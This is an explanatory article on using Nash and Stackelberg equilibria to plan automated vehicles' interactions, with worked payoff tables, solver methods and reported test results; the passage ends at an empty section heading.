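# Nash equilibrium as a model of interacting vehicles, and where equilibrium falls short of the best joint outcome

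## Driving as a game, and what a Nash equilibrium is

Two cars reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment, one from the south and one from the east. If both drive on, they collide. If both stop, they lose time and still have to work out who goes. What either driver should do depends on what the other does. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies situations like this, where each party's result depends on everyone's choices. Its best-known concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice.

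Engineers use Nash equilibrium to plan the driving of automated vehicles (AVs), in which software makes the driving decisions. The planner, the part of the software that works out where the car will drive over the next few seconds, can treat an encounter with another car as a game, compute an equilibrium, and carry out its own car's part. This is sensible only if equilibria are decent outcomes and other drivers behave roughly as the equilibrium predicts, and neither condition is obviously true.

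### Why it is not enough to predict the other car

In the more common design, which involves no game, the software first forecasts where every other car will go and then plans a path around those forecasts. The forecasts do not depend on the plan. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) point out in *INTERACT* that such a planner implicitly assumes that nobody will react to it, and that more accurate forecasts do not help, because they still leave out how the AV's plan affects the other cars' behaviour.

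In light traffic this hardly matters. In dense traffic the AV ends up waiting for a gap that would only open if it started to move. Roboticists call the extreme case the freezing robot problem. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* describes how, past a certain level of complexity, a robot's planner rates every way forward through pedestrians as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. A Google test car had a similar problem in 2009, according to the Irish Times' *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*. It could not get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the human drivers to stop completely, though the cause was a strict reading of the traffic rules rather than a forecast.

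Human drivers get out of this situation by moving. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who inches forward during a merge to find out whether the nearby cars will make room or hold their speed. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver who drifts towards the next lane so that the car behind will give way. A planner with fixed forecasts has no reason to make either move, because it assumes the other car will carry on regardless. Testing can also hide this problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) notes that popular traffic simulators often move the surrounding cars by simple rules or by replaying recordings, and a replayed car cannot react.

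At the other extreme, the planner could assume that other drivers will adapt to whatever the AV does. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that this just swaps the roles. In their example, a driver is passing a truck on the highway while a faster car tries to squeeze through the shrinking gap in front. Braking would let the other car in, while speeding up might close the gap soon enough to deter its driver. Both drivers are trying to influence each other. A planner that assumes the human will simply accommodate the AV can drive too aggressively. The human would also have to know the AV's future path, which is hardly realistic beyond a very short horizon.

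In a Stackelberg game, one party (the leader) commits first and the other responds. The solution is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) contrasts this with a Nash game, in which the players decide simultaneously and each one's choice is the best reply to the others'. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) bases the choice between the two models on whether an encounter is closer to a simultaneous negotiation or to one party committing first. Real crossings often have elements of both.

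### Players, plans, costs and best responses

To write an encounter down as a game, a modeller has to specify who the players are, which plans each of them can choose, and what every combination of plans costs each player. The players here are drivers, human or software. A plan can be as coarse as "go" or "yield", or as fine as a trajectory that gives the car's position at every moment. A cost is a number that the model has the driver minimise, and it combines delay, discomfort and danger. (Some authors use payoffs or rewards, which players maximise. It is the same thing with the sign flipped.)

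Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022), in *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, write γ_i for the plan of driver i, γ_-i for the plans of everyone else, γ for all the plans together, and J_i(γ) for what driver i pays when everybody follows γ. A best response for driver i is a plan that makes this cost as low as possible given γ_-i. A Nash equilibrium is a γ in which every driver's plan is a best response to the others. That is, for every driver i and every alternative plan γ_i',

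J_i(γ) ≤ J_i(γ_i', γ_-i)

The left side is driver i's current cost, and the right side is what that cost would be if driver i switched to γ_i' while all the others kept their strategies. In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) offer a test for equilibrium, which is that nobody would want to reconsider if all the players announced their plans at once.

The inequality rules out a gain only for a driver who switches alone while the others carry on as before. Two drivers could still gain by switching together, and the inequality does not show how the drivers arrived at γ.

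Zanardi and colleagues split each driver's cost into two parts:

J_i(γ) = J_i^prox(γ) + J_i^per(γ_i)

The personal cost J_i^per covers things like travel time and hard acceleration, and it depends only on the driver's own plan. The joint cost J_i^prox covers closeness to other cars and depends on everybody's plans. A common form of joint cost is zero beyond some safety distance and equals the square of the shortfall inside it. With a safety distance of 12.5 metres, a setting that Zanardi and colleagues plot, a car 10 metres away adds a cost of 6.25 at that instant and a car 5 metres away adds 56.25. They require that when one driver picks a path closer to the others at every moment, no driver's joint cost goes down, including their own. If the joint cost were zero and the drivers' options did not constrain one another, there would be no game, because each driver could find their best plan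 without considering the others.

### The crossing game

Here is the unmarked crossing with made-up numbers. Costs are in seconds of delay, driver A's first and driver B's second.

| | B goes | B yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A goes** | 100, 100 | 0, 3 |
| **A yields** | 3, 0 | 4, 4 |

A penalty of 100 seconds is very mild for a collision, but any penalty above 3 seconds gives the same equilibria. These are the cells where neither driver would gain by switching alone.

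- Both go (100, 100). Either driver could yield and pay 3 instead. Not an equilibrium.
- A goes, B yields (0, 3). If A yielded too, A would pay 4 instead of 0. If B went, B would pay 100 instead of 3. Neither gains, so this is an equilibrium.
- A yields, B goes (3, 0). By the same reasoning with the names swapped, this is also an equilibrium.
- Both yield (4, 4). Either driver could go and pay 0. Not an equilibrium.

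So the game has two "pure" equilibria, meaning that each driver picks a definite action. In each, one car goes and the other yields, which matches common sense about crossings. But the equilibria don't determine which car goes, and Zanardi and colleagues think this is arguably what makes driving interactions hard.

The table also shows why better forecasting does not get a frozen car moving. Suppose A is an AV that predicts first and plans second, and it forecasts that B will go with probability p. Going then has an expected cost of 100p for A, and yielding has an expected cost of 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p. Going has the lower expected cost only if p is below 4/101, or about 4 per cent. Suppose the forecaster learned from recordings in which half of the drivers in B's position went. Its forecast of 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but A then compares an expected cost of 50 for going with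 3.5 for yielding, and always yields. If B runs the same software, B yields too, and both cars wait at a cost of 4 each, which is not an equilibrium. The forecast does not account for how B's chance of going depends on what B sees A do.

Software that always takes the leader's role has the opposite fault. It predicts that B will yield if A goes, so A goes. If B makes the same prediction about A, both go and each receives a penalty of 100.

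### The gap game

In the crossing game, no outcome is better for both drivers than either equilibrium, but the gap game is different. Two drivers are in slow traffic shortly before two lanes merge. Each can keep a gap in front, so that traffic feeds in smoothly, or close it to gain a place.

| | B keeps | B closes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A keeps** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A closes** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

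- Both keep (2, 2). Either driver could close and pay 1. Not an equilibrium.
- One closes, the other keeps (1 and 4). The driver who keeps could close as well and pay 3 instead of 4. Not an equilibrium, whichever driver it is.
- Both close (3, 3). A driver who went back to keeping the gap would pay 4. This is an equilibrium, and the only one.

Closing is the best response whatever the other driver does, because 1 is less than 2 and 3 is less than 4. Neither driver therefore needs to predict the other's choice.

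The social cost of a joint plan is the sum of all the drivers' costs, and it measures how good the plan is for the group, not just how stable it is. The social optimum is the joint plan with the lowest social cost. In the gap game, the social cost is 4 when both keep, 5 when one closes and 6 when both close, so the social optimum is for both to keep, and the equilibrium, where both close, has the highest social cost. In the crossing game, the social cost is 200 when both go, 8 when both yield and 3 at either equilibrium, so both equilibria are optimal. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by that of the optimum.

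Adding up costs assumes that a second of A's time counts the same as a second of B's, which is disputable. A Pareto improvement is a weaker idea that avoids this assumption. It is a change of joint plan that makes at least one driver better off and no driver worse off. Going from "both close" to "both keep" lowers each driver's cost from 3 to 2, so it is a Pareto improvement. The drivers' only equilibrium is therefore worse for both of them than an outcome they could reach without any new road or rule. Swapping who goes first at the crossing is not a Pareto improvement, because it moves the delay from one driver to the other and leaves the social cost at 3.

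The drivers don't get there because each considers only their own time. Whatever B does, A saves one second by closing the gap and delays B by two, and B's choice has the same effect on A. When both close the gap, each ends up one second worse off than if neither had.

The result depends on the costs, though. If the cost of both closing rises from 3 to 5, say because it now means hard braking, the best response to a driver who closes is to keep. The game then has two equilibria with one driver closing and the other keeping, like the crossing game, and "both close" is no longer an equilibrium. So showing that a stretch of road traps its drivers in a bad equilibrium requires measuring the actual costs.

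### Trajectories, reactions and shared limits

Go and yield are single choices, but driving takes several seconds, so it matters how drivers can respond to what they observe along the way. An open-loop strategy is a trajectory that the driver fixes in advance, such as reaching 30 km/h, entering the crossing at second 4 and leaving it at second 6. A feedback strategy is a rule that chooses an action based on the current situation, such as going if the other car has slowed by the time it is 20 metres away and braking otherwise.

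The choice between open-loop and feedback strategies changes what an equilibrium is. With open-loop strategies, a driver considering a different plan treats the other car's trajectory as fixed, so inching forward cannot influence it. With feedback strategies, the other driver's rule responds to the situation the new plan creates, so inching forward may help. Zanardi and colleagues use open-loop strategies for their mathematical results. Fisac and colleagues use feedback for the slow strategic part of the problem, looking five seconds ahead in half-second steps and letting the human respond at each step to the AV's current action. In their simulated overtaking, the AV comes up behind a slower car and has an incentive to press its driver to move over. If the driver stays put, the AV changes lanes and passes. An AV planning against a fixed trajectory would have no reason to press the driver.

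The crossing table counts a crash as equal to 100 seconds of delay, which implies that a driver would accept a crash to save 101 seconds. Many modellers prefer to forbid crashes outright. A's available plans then depend on what B does, since A may not go if B is going. The ordinary definition of a Nash equilibrium no longer fits, because it gives each player a fixed list of plans. Naidja, Revilloud and colleagues (2024) make this argument for cars at a crossing in *GTP-UDrive*.

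The generalized Nash equilibrium fixes this problem. *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Käfer, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) defines it by starting from the set of joint plans that satisfy all the rules. Given the other cars' plans, a car's permitted plans are those that keep the combination inside that set. The equilibrium condition is the same inequality as before, except that the alternatives γ_i' range only over the permitted plans. In the paper's highway model, two cars in one lane must keep a minimum distance, and two cars side by side may not swap lanes at the same moment. The cars affect each other only through these rules, since each car's cost depends only on its own speed, lane, acceleration and lane changes. Zanardi and colleagues instead put the interaction between drivers into the costs.

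In the crossing game, ruling out the outcome where both cars go leaves the same two equilibria. In other games, shared limits add a great many. Suppose two merging cars share 10 metres of spare road and each wants as much of it as possible. If A takes 7 metres and B takes 3, neither can take more without exceeding the 10-metre limit, so this split is a generalized equilibrium. So is every other split that uses all 10 metres, such as 5 and 5.

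Planners of this type have run on real cars. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Rahal and colleagues, 2026) describes two encounters between an automated Renault Zoé and a human-driven car at a four-way crossing without signals, on a test track near Versailles. Both cars were turning left from opposite sides. In one encounter, the Zoé slowed to about 2 metres per second, the human cleared the shared area at around 5.9 seconds, and the Zoé crossed behind without stopping. In the other, the Zoé went first. The computation took under 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough for driving. Two encounters cannot show that the human was playing the equilibrium, and in the second the human was far enough back that there was little to negotiate.

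### Where the idea came from

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built game theory largely around two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Traffic is not zero-sum, since both drivers lose in a crash. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, dropped the restriction. He defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. He proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random with fixed probabilities (a mixed equilibrium). He also noted that all equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game give the players the same expected result, but that this need not hold in other games. At the crossing, for example, A's loss is 0 in one equilibrium and 3 in the other.

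Researchers have doubted that Nash equilibrium predicts behaviour since the concept was new. Holt and Roth recount that in January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran an experiment to show that people would not necessarily play the equilibrium. Their game had the same structure as the gap game. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw the payoffs on a blackboard and made up a story about two prisoners to go with them, which gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name. In that experiment and many later ones, players often cooperated to some degree.

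Hideyuki Kita's *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (1999) was an early use of game theory in traffic research. Earlier studies of motorway on-ramps had mostly looked at how through traffic affects a merging car. Kita observed that the merging car also affects through traffic, because a through car often moves over to let it in. He modelled the pair as a two-person non-zero-sum game in which each driver forecasts the other's action and picks the best reply, and he applied the model to videotaped traffic. Kita wanted to describe what human drivers do. An AV planner that uses the same mathematics needs the equilibrium both to predict what the other driver will do and to determine what the AV should do, and an equilibrium can be good for one purpose and bad for the other.

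An equilibrium can fall short in three ways. It can leave both drivers worse off even though each chooses a best response, as in the gap game. There can be several equilibria, as at the crossing, where the drivers collide if A acts on the equilibrium in which A goes and B acts on the one in which B goes. Finally, people may not follow the equilibrium. Mustafa and colleagues raise this objection to game-theoretic planners in general, because human drivers can be inconsistent and reason only to a limited depth. An AV that relies on an exact best response from the car opposite may therefore not get one.

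## How equilibrium trajectories are computed

The equilibria of the crossing game can be read from a table with four cells. A planner on the road can't list every option in a table, because a car can brake and steer in endlessly many ways. It has to compute equilibrium trajectories from a model of how cars move and a cost function for each driver, usually several times a second.

*ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) describes a typical setup. A motion model computes the cars' next state (their positions, headings and speeds) from their current state and controls (acceleration and turning), one short time step at a time. Each driver's cost grows with distance from where that driver wants to end up, with heavy use of the controls and with closeness to other cars. Hard constraints keep the cars on the road and prevent the circles drawn around them from overlapping. The unknowns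 are the controls of every car at every time step, which is roughly 240 numbers for three cars and a 40-step plan.

Because the planner solves for all the cars, it needs the other drivers' cost functions. Le Cleac'h and colleagues assume that it has a fairly good estimate of them, which it could in principle work out from how the other cars have been moving. The car normally carries out only the beginning of the plan and then solves the whole problem again with new observations, a method called model predictive control. This lets the car react to surprises even when each plan is open-loop.

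### Taking turns

Iterative best response is the most direct method. It starts with a guess for every car's trajectory. It then holds all the trajectories but one fixed and finds the best trajectory for the remaining car, which is ordinary path planning around obstacles whose movements are known. It repeats this for each car in turn until a full round changes no trajectory. If every response was exact, the result is a Nash equilibrium by definition.

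In the crossing game, suppose both drivers start by yielding. A responds first and switches to going, which cuts A's cost from 4 to 0. B then compares a cost of 3 for yielding with 100 for going and keeps yielding, so the process stops with A going first. If B had responded first, B would have gone first. If both respond at the same moment, both switch to going, then both switch back to yielding, and this continues forever. The order in which the drivers respond can therefore determine which equilibrium the process reaches, or whether it reaches one at all.

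Le Cleac'h and colleagues note that theory guarantees convergence only under very restrictive conditions. One helpful case is a potential game, in which the change in a driver's cost from switching plans always equals the change in one shared function, the potential. The crossing game is a potential game, with a potential of 97 when both drivers go, 4 when both yield and 0 at either equilibrium. If A switches from yielding to going while B yields, both A's cost and the potential fall by 4. Every improving switch lowers the potential, so drivers who improve their plans one at a time never return to an earlier combination of plans.

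Käfer and colleagues use this property for highway driving, where a plan mixes smooth choices (speed) with discrete ones (which lane, and which gap in it). When a car's turn comes, their method finds the stretches of each lane that the other cars leave free at each time step. These stretches become the nodes of a graph, known as a graph of convex sets, and an edge connects two stretches if the car can get from one to the other in one time step. The best response is the path through this graph that minimizes the car's objective function, including the exact position and speed inside each stretch.

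Finding that path exactly means deciding yes or no for every edge, which is hard in general. The method makes the problem much easier by allowing fractions between 0 and 1. If the solution still contains only zeros and ones, it is the true best response across all lanes and gaps. Käfer and colleagues saw this happen in all their simulations but could not prove that it always will. They guarantee that in the long run no driver can gain more than ε by deviating, provided every response is within ε of the best one, but they acknowledge that this condition is difficult to verify.

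The method is also slow. In a test with six cars on four lanes, two cars had to merge from a lane that ends. The method needed only two rounds of turns, but took 297 seconds on a laptop to compute about nine seconds of driving.

Distelzweig and colleagues, in *Driving is a Game* (December 2025), get a much faster version by giving up on new trajectories. Their planner, BIBeR, generates 128 candidate trajectories for the AV, and a learned forecaster supplies five for each surrounding car. The turns only change the weights on these candidates. A candidate's reward R combines progress, comfort and penalties for coming near the other cars' candidates, which count according to their current weights. The update is

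new weight = old weight × e^(c·R)

Here c is the planner's confidence, between 0 and 1, that a given car is behaving as the game assumes. After each observation, Bayes' rule raises c if the game predicted the car's behavior more accurately than the original forecast did, and lowers it otherwise. At full confidence, if one candidate's reward is one point higher than another's, its weight relative to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 each round. At a confidence of 0.2 the factor is only 1.2, so the planner stays close to the original forecast.

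With ten rounds, the total computation takes 257 milliseconds, of which 172 go to forecasting and generating candidates. Most of the benefit comes from the first round. In simulated traffic with learned, fairly human-like drivers, BIBeR scored 70.0 on a set of difficult lane changes, while a planner that chose among the same kind of candidates but assumed constant speed for the other cars scored 63.4. On a random mix of driving situations, BIBeR did slightly worse than that planner (86.5 against 89.5). The method at best approximates an equilibrium, because the cars can choose only from a short list, each response shifts weights instead of being a best response, and the number of rounds is fixed.

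### Solving for all the cars at once

The alternative to taking turns is to write down the condition that each driver's plan must satisfy and solve all the conditions together. A smooth cost curve has zero slope at its minimum, so at an equilibrium the slope of A's cost with respect to A's controls must be zero, and likewise for B.

Take the two merging cars with 10 metres of spare road between them, and suppose now that each driver would like exactly 7 metres. A takes a metres and pays ½(a − 7)², and B takes b metres and pays ½(b − 7)². If together they take more than 10, each also pays a penalty of ½ρ(a + b − 10)², where ρ sets how severe the penalty is. Setting the slopes to zero gives

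(a − 7) + ρ(a + b − 10) = 0
(b − 7) + ρ(a + b − 10) = 0

These two linear equations can be solved in one step, and with ρ = 1 the solution is a = b = 5.67. A game with linear motion and quadratic costs, like this one, is called a linear-quadratic game. When such a game has a single equilibrium, there is an exact formula for it.

Real vehicle motion is not linear and driving costs are not quadratic, so a solver has to approximate repeatedly. The solver iLQGames, which David Fridovich-Keil and colleagues published in 2020, starts from guessed trajectories and replaces the motion model with a linear one and each cost with a quadratic one, both accurate near the guess. It solves this simpler game to get a feedback rule for every car, uses those rules to improve the guess, and then approximates again around the new trajectories.

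Le Cleac'h and colleagues found two weaknesses in this method. The trajectories sometimes swung back and forth without settling, and iLQGames does not handle hard rules directly, so collisions have to be discouraged with a large penalty. In the merging example, the two cars overshoot the 10 metres by 4/(1 + 2ρ), which is 1.33 metres at ρ = 1 and still 2 centimetres at ρ = 100. A larger penalty reduces the violation but slows the solver down. In their crossing scenario with two or four road users, they had to raise the penalty tenfold because iLQGames otherwise never met the collision rule to the required accuracy.

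Their own solver, ALGAMES, adds a second term to the penalty. Each driver i minimises

L_i = J_i + μ_i·D + λ·C + ½ρC²

J_i is the driver's cost, D measures any violation of the laws of motion, and C measures how far the plan breaks a rule such as the 10-metre limit. The multipliers μ_i and λ act as prices on those violations. One run goes like this:

1. Guess trajectories for all the cars, by default by letting them roll on with no control input.
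2. Collect all the slopes that ought to be zero, together with the equations of motion. Use Newton's method, which approximates these equations by linear ones and jumps to their solution. If a jump does not reduce the error enough, shorten it. Repeat until the error is small.
3. Replace λ by λ + ρC, or by zero if that is negative, multiply ρ by 10, and return to step 2 until the plan breaks no rule by more than a tiny tolerance.

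With λ = 0 and ρ = 1, the merging cars overshoot by 1.33 metres, as before. The update raises λ to 1.33 and ρ to 10, which reduces the overshoot to 6 centimetres. A second update reduces it to 0.3 millimetres. Over these updates, λ approaches 2, the value at which each driver chooses 5 metres instead of 7.

The equal split comes from the solver. Unequal splits are also generalized equilibria, as long as neither driver gets more than 7 metres, but they need a different multiplier λ (the weight on breaking the shared rule) for each driver. ALGAMES uses the same λ for both, so it finds only equilibria of that kind, called normalized Nash equilibria. Le Cleac'h and colleagues interpret this as a kind of fairness, though actual drivers have not agreed to it.

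The table gives average solution times in milliseconds for five-second plans. The road users are cars and, in the crossing scenario, sometimes a pedestrian.

| Scenario | Road users | ALGAMES | iLQGames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging | 2 | 38 | 104 |
| Merging | 3 | 89 | 197 |
| Merging | 4 | 860 | 705 |
| Crossing | 2 | 50 | 752 |
| Crossing | 3 | 116 | 362 |
| Crossing | 4 | 509 | 1905 |

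In a three-car merge run from 1,000 slightly different starting positions, ALGAMES failed only 5 times and iLQGames only 3 times. ALGAMES typically fails because of its crude first guess, in which the cars roll on with no control. A fast car can then drive straight through a slower one in front, and the solver may get stuck with the two overlapping. Newton's method is guaranteed to succeed only from a guess that is already close to a solution.

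Le Cleac'h and colleagues also tested whether this solves the freezing robot problem. A car had to merge onto a crowded highway from 100 different starting positions. With a planner that assumed the other cars would hold their course and speed, it had to wait for all of them to pass in 85 per cent of the runs. With ALGAMES, it merged between them in 96 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours ALGAMES, because constant speed is about the simplest forecast possible. They also gave two cars different starting guesses to see whether they would settle on different equilibria, a test of agreement between the cars rather than of computation.

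### Minimising one function

In a potential game, a joint plan with the lowest possible potential is always a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who could gain by switching plans would lower the potential further. The planner can therefore find an equilibrium by minimising one function for all the cars together, which ordinary optimisation software can do.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, give a form of cost for which this works. Driver i pays

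V_i = α·V_i^self + β·(sum of V_ij over the other drivers j)

The first part depends only on the driver's own plan, and V_ij is driver i's cost of being close to driver j. V_ij must equal V_ji, so that being close has the same cost for both drivers in a pair. The potential is then the sum of all the drivers' own parts plus each pair's closeness cost, counted once. If driver i changes plan, V_i and the potential change by the same amount, because the terms that don't involve i stay the same. The symmetry is a real restriction, because a cyclist and a lorry driver, for example, don't face the same danger in a near miss.

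Minimising the potential does not necessarily minimise the total cost. In the gap game, the potential is 0 when both vehicles keep the gap, −1 when one closes it and −2 when both close it, so minimising it selects the outcome with the highest total cost.

To save time, Liu and Liu take only a few Newton steps at each moment, starting from the previous moment's solution shifted forward. They tested this on five simulated cars at an intersection, replanning every 0.24 seconds. Two or three steps were enough while the cars were far apart, because the game hardly changed from one moment to the next. When the cars met in the middle, where their interaction matters most, the difference from the solution found by a thorough search grew from around 0.0001 to around 1 (in the units of the controls). More steps reduce the average error, and the calculation was still much faster than the thorough search.

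### Testing every candidate for profitable deviations

All these methods start from trajectories and improve them. In *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025) instead build joint plans step by step and discard those that fail an equilibrium test. They first prepare a graph for each car, whose nodes are combinations of position, heading, speed and steering angle and whose edges are one-second movements the car can physically make. An outer search then extends joint plans one second at a time, always continuing with the plan that has the lowest estimated value of a chosen overall cost function. For each plan it considers, an inner search holds the plans of all the cars but one fixed and looks for a route with a lower cost for that car. If it finds one, the joint plan is not an equilibrium and the outer search drops it.

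If a whole plan passes the test, so does every beginning of it, because any change that lowers a car's cost on the first part would also lower its cost on the whole. Once a partial plan fails, the search can therefore ignore everything that continues from it. The first complete plan that passes is the equilibrium with the lowest overall cost on the graph. The engineer can control which equilibrium this is by changing how much weight each car has in the overall cost. At a simulated crossing, car 1 crossed first when it had at least half of the weight, and otherwise car 2 did.

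The guarantee covers only deviations that bring a car to the same place, at the same speed and after the same number of steps as in the original plan. The proof requires this so that the rest of the plan still fits, and the inner search checks no other deviations. A driver might do better by finishing ten metres further on or in another lane, so a plan that passes the test may not be a Nash equilibrium in the ordinary sense.

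Search time varies widely with the road layout. With two cars, the search took between a few milliseconds and about 5 seconds. With three, it took about 0.04 seconds at a simple crossroads and up to 526 seconds on a race track. Building the graphs takes additional time, several hours for one overtaking scenario, but the same graph can be reused in other scenarios. Engle and colleagues also had cars follow different equilibria of the same game, and in most cases the cars collided.

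### Local equilibria and the Nash gap

Suppose B will occupy the crossing from second 5 to second 7. A could enter at second 3 and be out before B arrives, or wait until second 8. A's cost increases with each second it waits and rises sharply if it gets close to B. If the solver's first guess has A entering at second 9, small improvements move the entry to second 8 and then stop, because entering slightly earlier would bring A too close to B. Entering at second 3 would save another 5 seconds, but to get there the solver would have to pass through plans in which the cars collide. It therefore returns a local equilibrium, in which no driver can do better by making a small change to its own plan, though a large change might help. The original definition requires a global equilibrium, in which no driver can do better by changing its own plan in any way.

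Engle and colleagues show the same effect with a car stuck behind another on a narrow road. A local solver whose first guess kept the car behind returned a plan without overtaking, while their search found an equilibrium in which the car overtakes. ALGAMES and iLQGames are both local solvers. A zero slope does not guarantee even a local equilibrium, since the slope of a car's cost is also zero at a local maximum.

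A solver may also stop before the plans have settled, consider only a handful of candidates, or use a model of motion too crude for the real car. Its answer is therefore worth checking independently of how the solver found it.

The check is to ask how much each driver could still gain. Käfer and colleagues define a driver's regret as the cost they pay under the joint plan minus the lowest cost they could get by switching alone:

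r_i(γ) = J_i(γ) − min J_i(γ_i', γ_-i)

The minimum is over all plans γ_i' available to driver i. Regret is never negative, and a joint plan is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every driver's regret is zero. Regret has the same units as the cost, so it is hard to judge whether a regret of 0.5 is large. Dividing it by the driver's current cost J_i gives the relative gap r_i/J_i, and the relative Nash gap of a joint plan is the largest of these ratios. A gap of 2 per cent means that no driver could cut their cost by more than 2 per cent.

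At the crossing, "both yield" has a relative gap of 100 per cent, since either driver could go and reduce a cost of 4 to 0. In the gap game, "both keep" has a gap of 50 per cent and "both close" has a gap of zero. The ratio can mislead when costs are near zero, and adding a constant to everybody's cost changes it without changing the equilibria. The minimum used to calculate the gap must be global. A check that uses the solver's local method and starting point will repeat the solver's mistake and give a gap of zero.

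The software in Naidja and colleagues' automated Renault Zoé searches for the pair of trajectories with the smallest gap, which is the sum of what each driver could gain by changing only their own trajectory. It uses particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate pairs move through the space of plans, each drawn towards the best pair it has found so far and the best that any of them has found. Computing the exact gains would take too long, so the software tests only a random sample of deviations. The estimated gap can therefore be too low but never too high, and an estimate of zero does not prove that the pair is an equilibrium.

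### Leaders and followers

A Stackelberg game needs a different calculation because the leader takes the follower's best reply into account when choosing. The hierarchical planner of Fisac and colleagues uses dynamic programming, starting with the last half-second of a five-second window. For every combination of positions and speeds on a grid, it goes through the AV's possible actions, finds the human's best reply to each, and stores the value of the best outcome. Then it moves back half a second and repeats the calculation, using the stored values for what comes later. The result is a feedback strategy that covers every situation on the grid.

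However, the grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities it covers. Fisac and colleagues therefore used a simplified model of the cars for this stage. A second planner, with a realistic model of motion, then uses the stored values to compute the actual trajectory. They demonstrated the method with two cars, and Le Cleac'h and colleagues expect that more cars would make it too slow for real-time use.

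Using open-loop trajectories avoids the grid but can make the Stackelberg solution absurd. *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2019), an earlier version of the solver paper, illustrates a problem that Fisac and colleagues had pointed out. If each car's cost depends only on its own trajectory and avoiding a collision is a hard rule, the leader can pick its favourite trajectory as if the road were empty, because the follower must avoid a collision whatever the leader does. In the paper's example, a slow leader cuts in front of a fast car, which has to adapt. Nash equilibrium does not give either car this automatic right of way.

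In September 2026, *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* compared Nash and Stackelberg controllers on one-tenth-scale cars approaching a crossing. Each car chooses from a short list of accelerations by predicting the result of holding each one for 1.5 seconds. The Nash controller evaluates every pair of accelerations for the two cars and picks the pair with the lowest potential. The Stackelberg controller finds the follower's best reply to each of the leader's options, then picks the option that is best for the leader given that reply.

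| Setup | Result on the physical cars |
| --- | --- |
| Nash, equal distances | Both stop and stay stopped |
| Nash, one car 20 cm closer | One passes, then the other |
| Stackelberg, one leader and one follower, equal distances | The leader passes first |
| Stackelberg, both leaders | Collision |
| Stackelberg, both followers | Both stop |

In the crossing table, "both yield" is not an equilibrium, so the standstill in the first row needs explaining. The researchers attribute it to the symmetric costs. The short horizon probably contributes, since waiting adds little to a car's cost over 1.5 seconds while a near miss adds a lot. Standing still can then be the lowest-cost plan in every game, even though neither car ever gets across. Another possible cause is that both cars run the same search and break ties the same way, so each picks the equilibrium in which it yields.

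Fixed roles get the cars moving, provided both cars assign the lead to the same car. In the simulation where both cars acted as leaders, the researchers recorded that one car yielded safely. But the cars' centres came within 2.3 centimetres of each other in that simulation, which is an overlap for cars of this size, so the collision between the physical cars is less surprising than the researchers suggest.

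This controller includes the risk of collision in the costs, so the leader does not always have right of way. A leader yielded to a car that kept driving at constant speed. When the other car approached fast and then braked unexpectedly, the Nash controller and the Stackelberg follower stayed stopped even after the way was clear, but the Stackelberg leader went ahead. No decision took longer than 0.76 milliseconds, but the test involved only two cars, each choosing from a short list of accelerations along a fixed straight path.

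## When selfish driving costs more than a joint plan

A planner can find a Nash equilibrium and still end up with bad plans, as in the gap game. A better solver would not help there, because the game has no other equilibrium.

Two ratios measure the loss from selfish driving. The price of anarchy divides the social cost of the worst equilibrium by that of the optimum, and the price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. A ratio of 1 means that the equilibrium is as good as the optimum, and a ratio of 2 means that its social cost is twice as high.

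In the gap game, the total cost is 6 at the equilibrium and 4 at the optimum, so both ratios are 6/4 = 1.5. In the crossing game, both equilibria are optimal, so both ratios are 1.

The ratios differ from each other when the two drivers have different amounts at stake. Suppose A is in a hurry, so A's cost is 10 seconds instead of 3 if only A yields, and 11 if both yield. B's costs stay the same.

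| | B goes | B yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A goes** | 100, 100 | 0, 3 |
| **A yields** | 10, 0 | 11, 4 |

The equilibria are the same as before. If B yields, A prefers going (0 against 11), and if B goes, A prefers yielding (10 against 100). But the social cost is now 3 when A goes first and 10 when B goes first. The price of anarchy is 10/3, or about 3.3, and the price of stability is 1. (There is also a mixed equilibrium, with an expected total of about 14.9. Zanardi and colleagues define the price of anarchy over pure equilibria only, and the 10/3 follows their definition.)

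A high price of stability is harder to fix. In the gap game, the outcome improves only if someone changes the drivers' costs or binds them to an agreement. At the hurried crossing, the drivers only need to reach the better equilibrium, though how they would settle on one is a separate problem. Moving from the worse equilibrium to the better one saves A 10 seconds but delays B by 3, so B has no reason to want the change.

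### Road space as a contested resource

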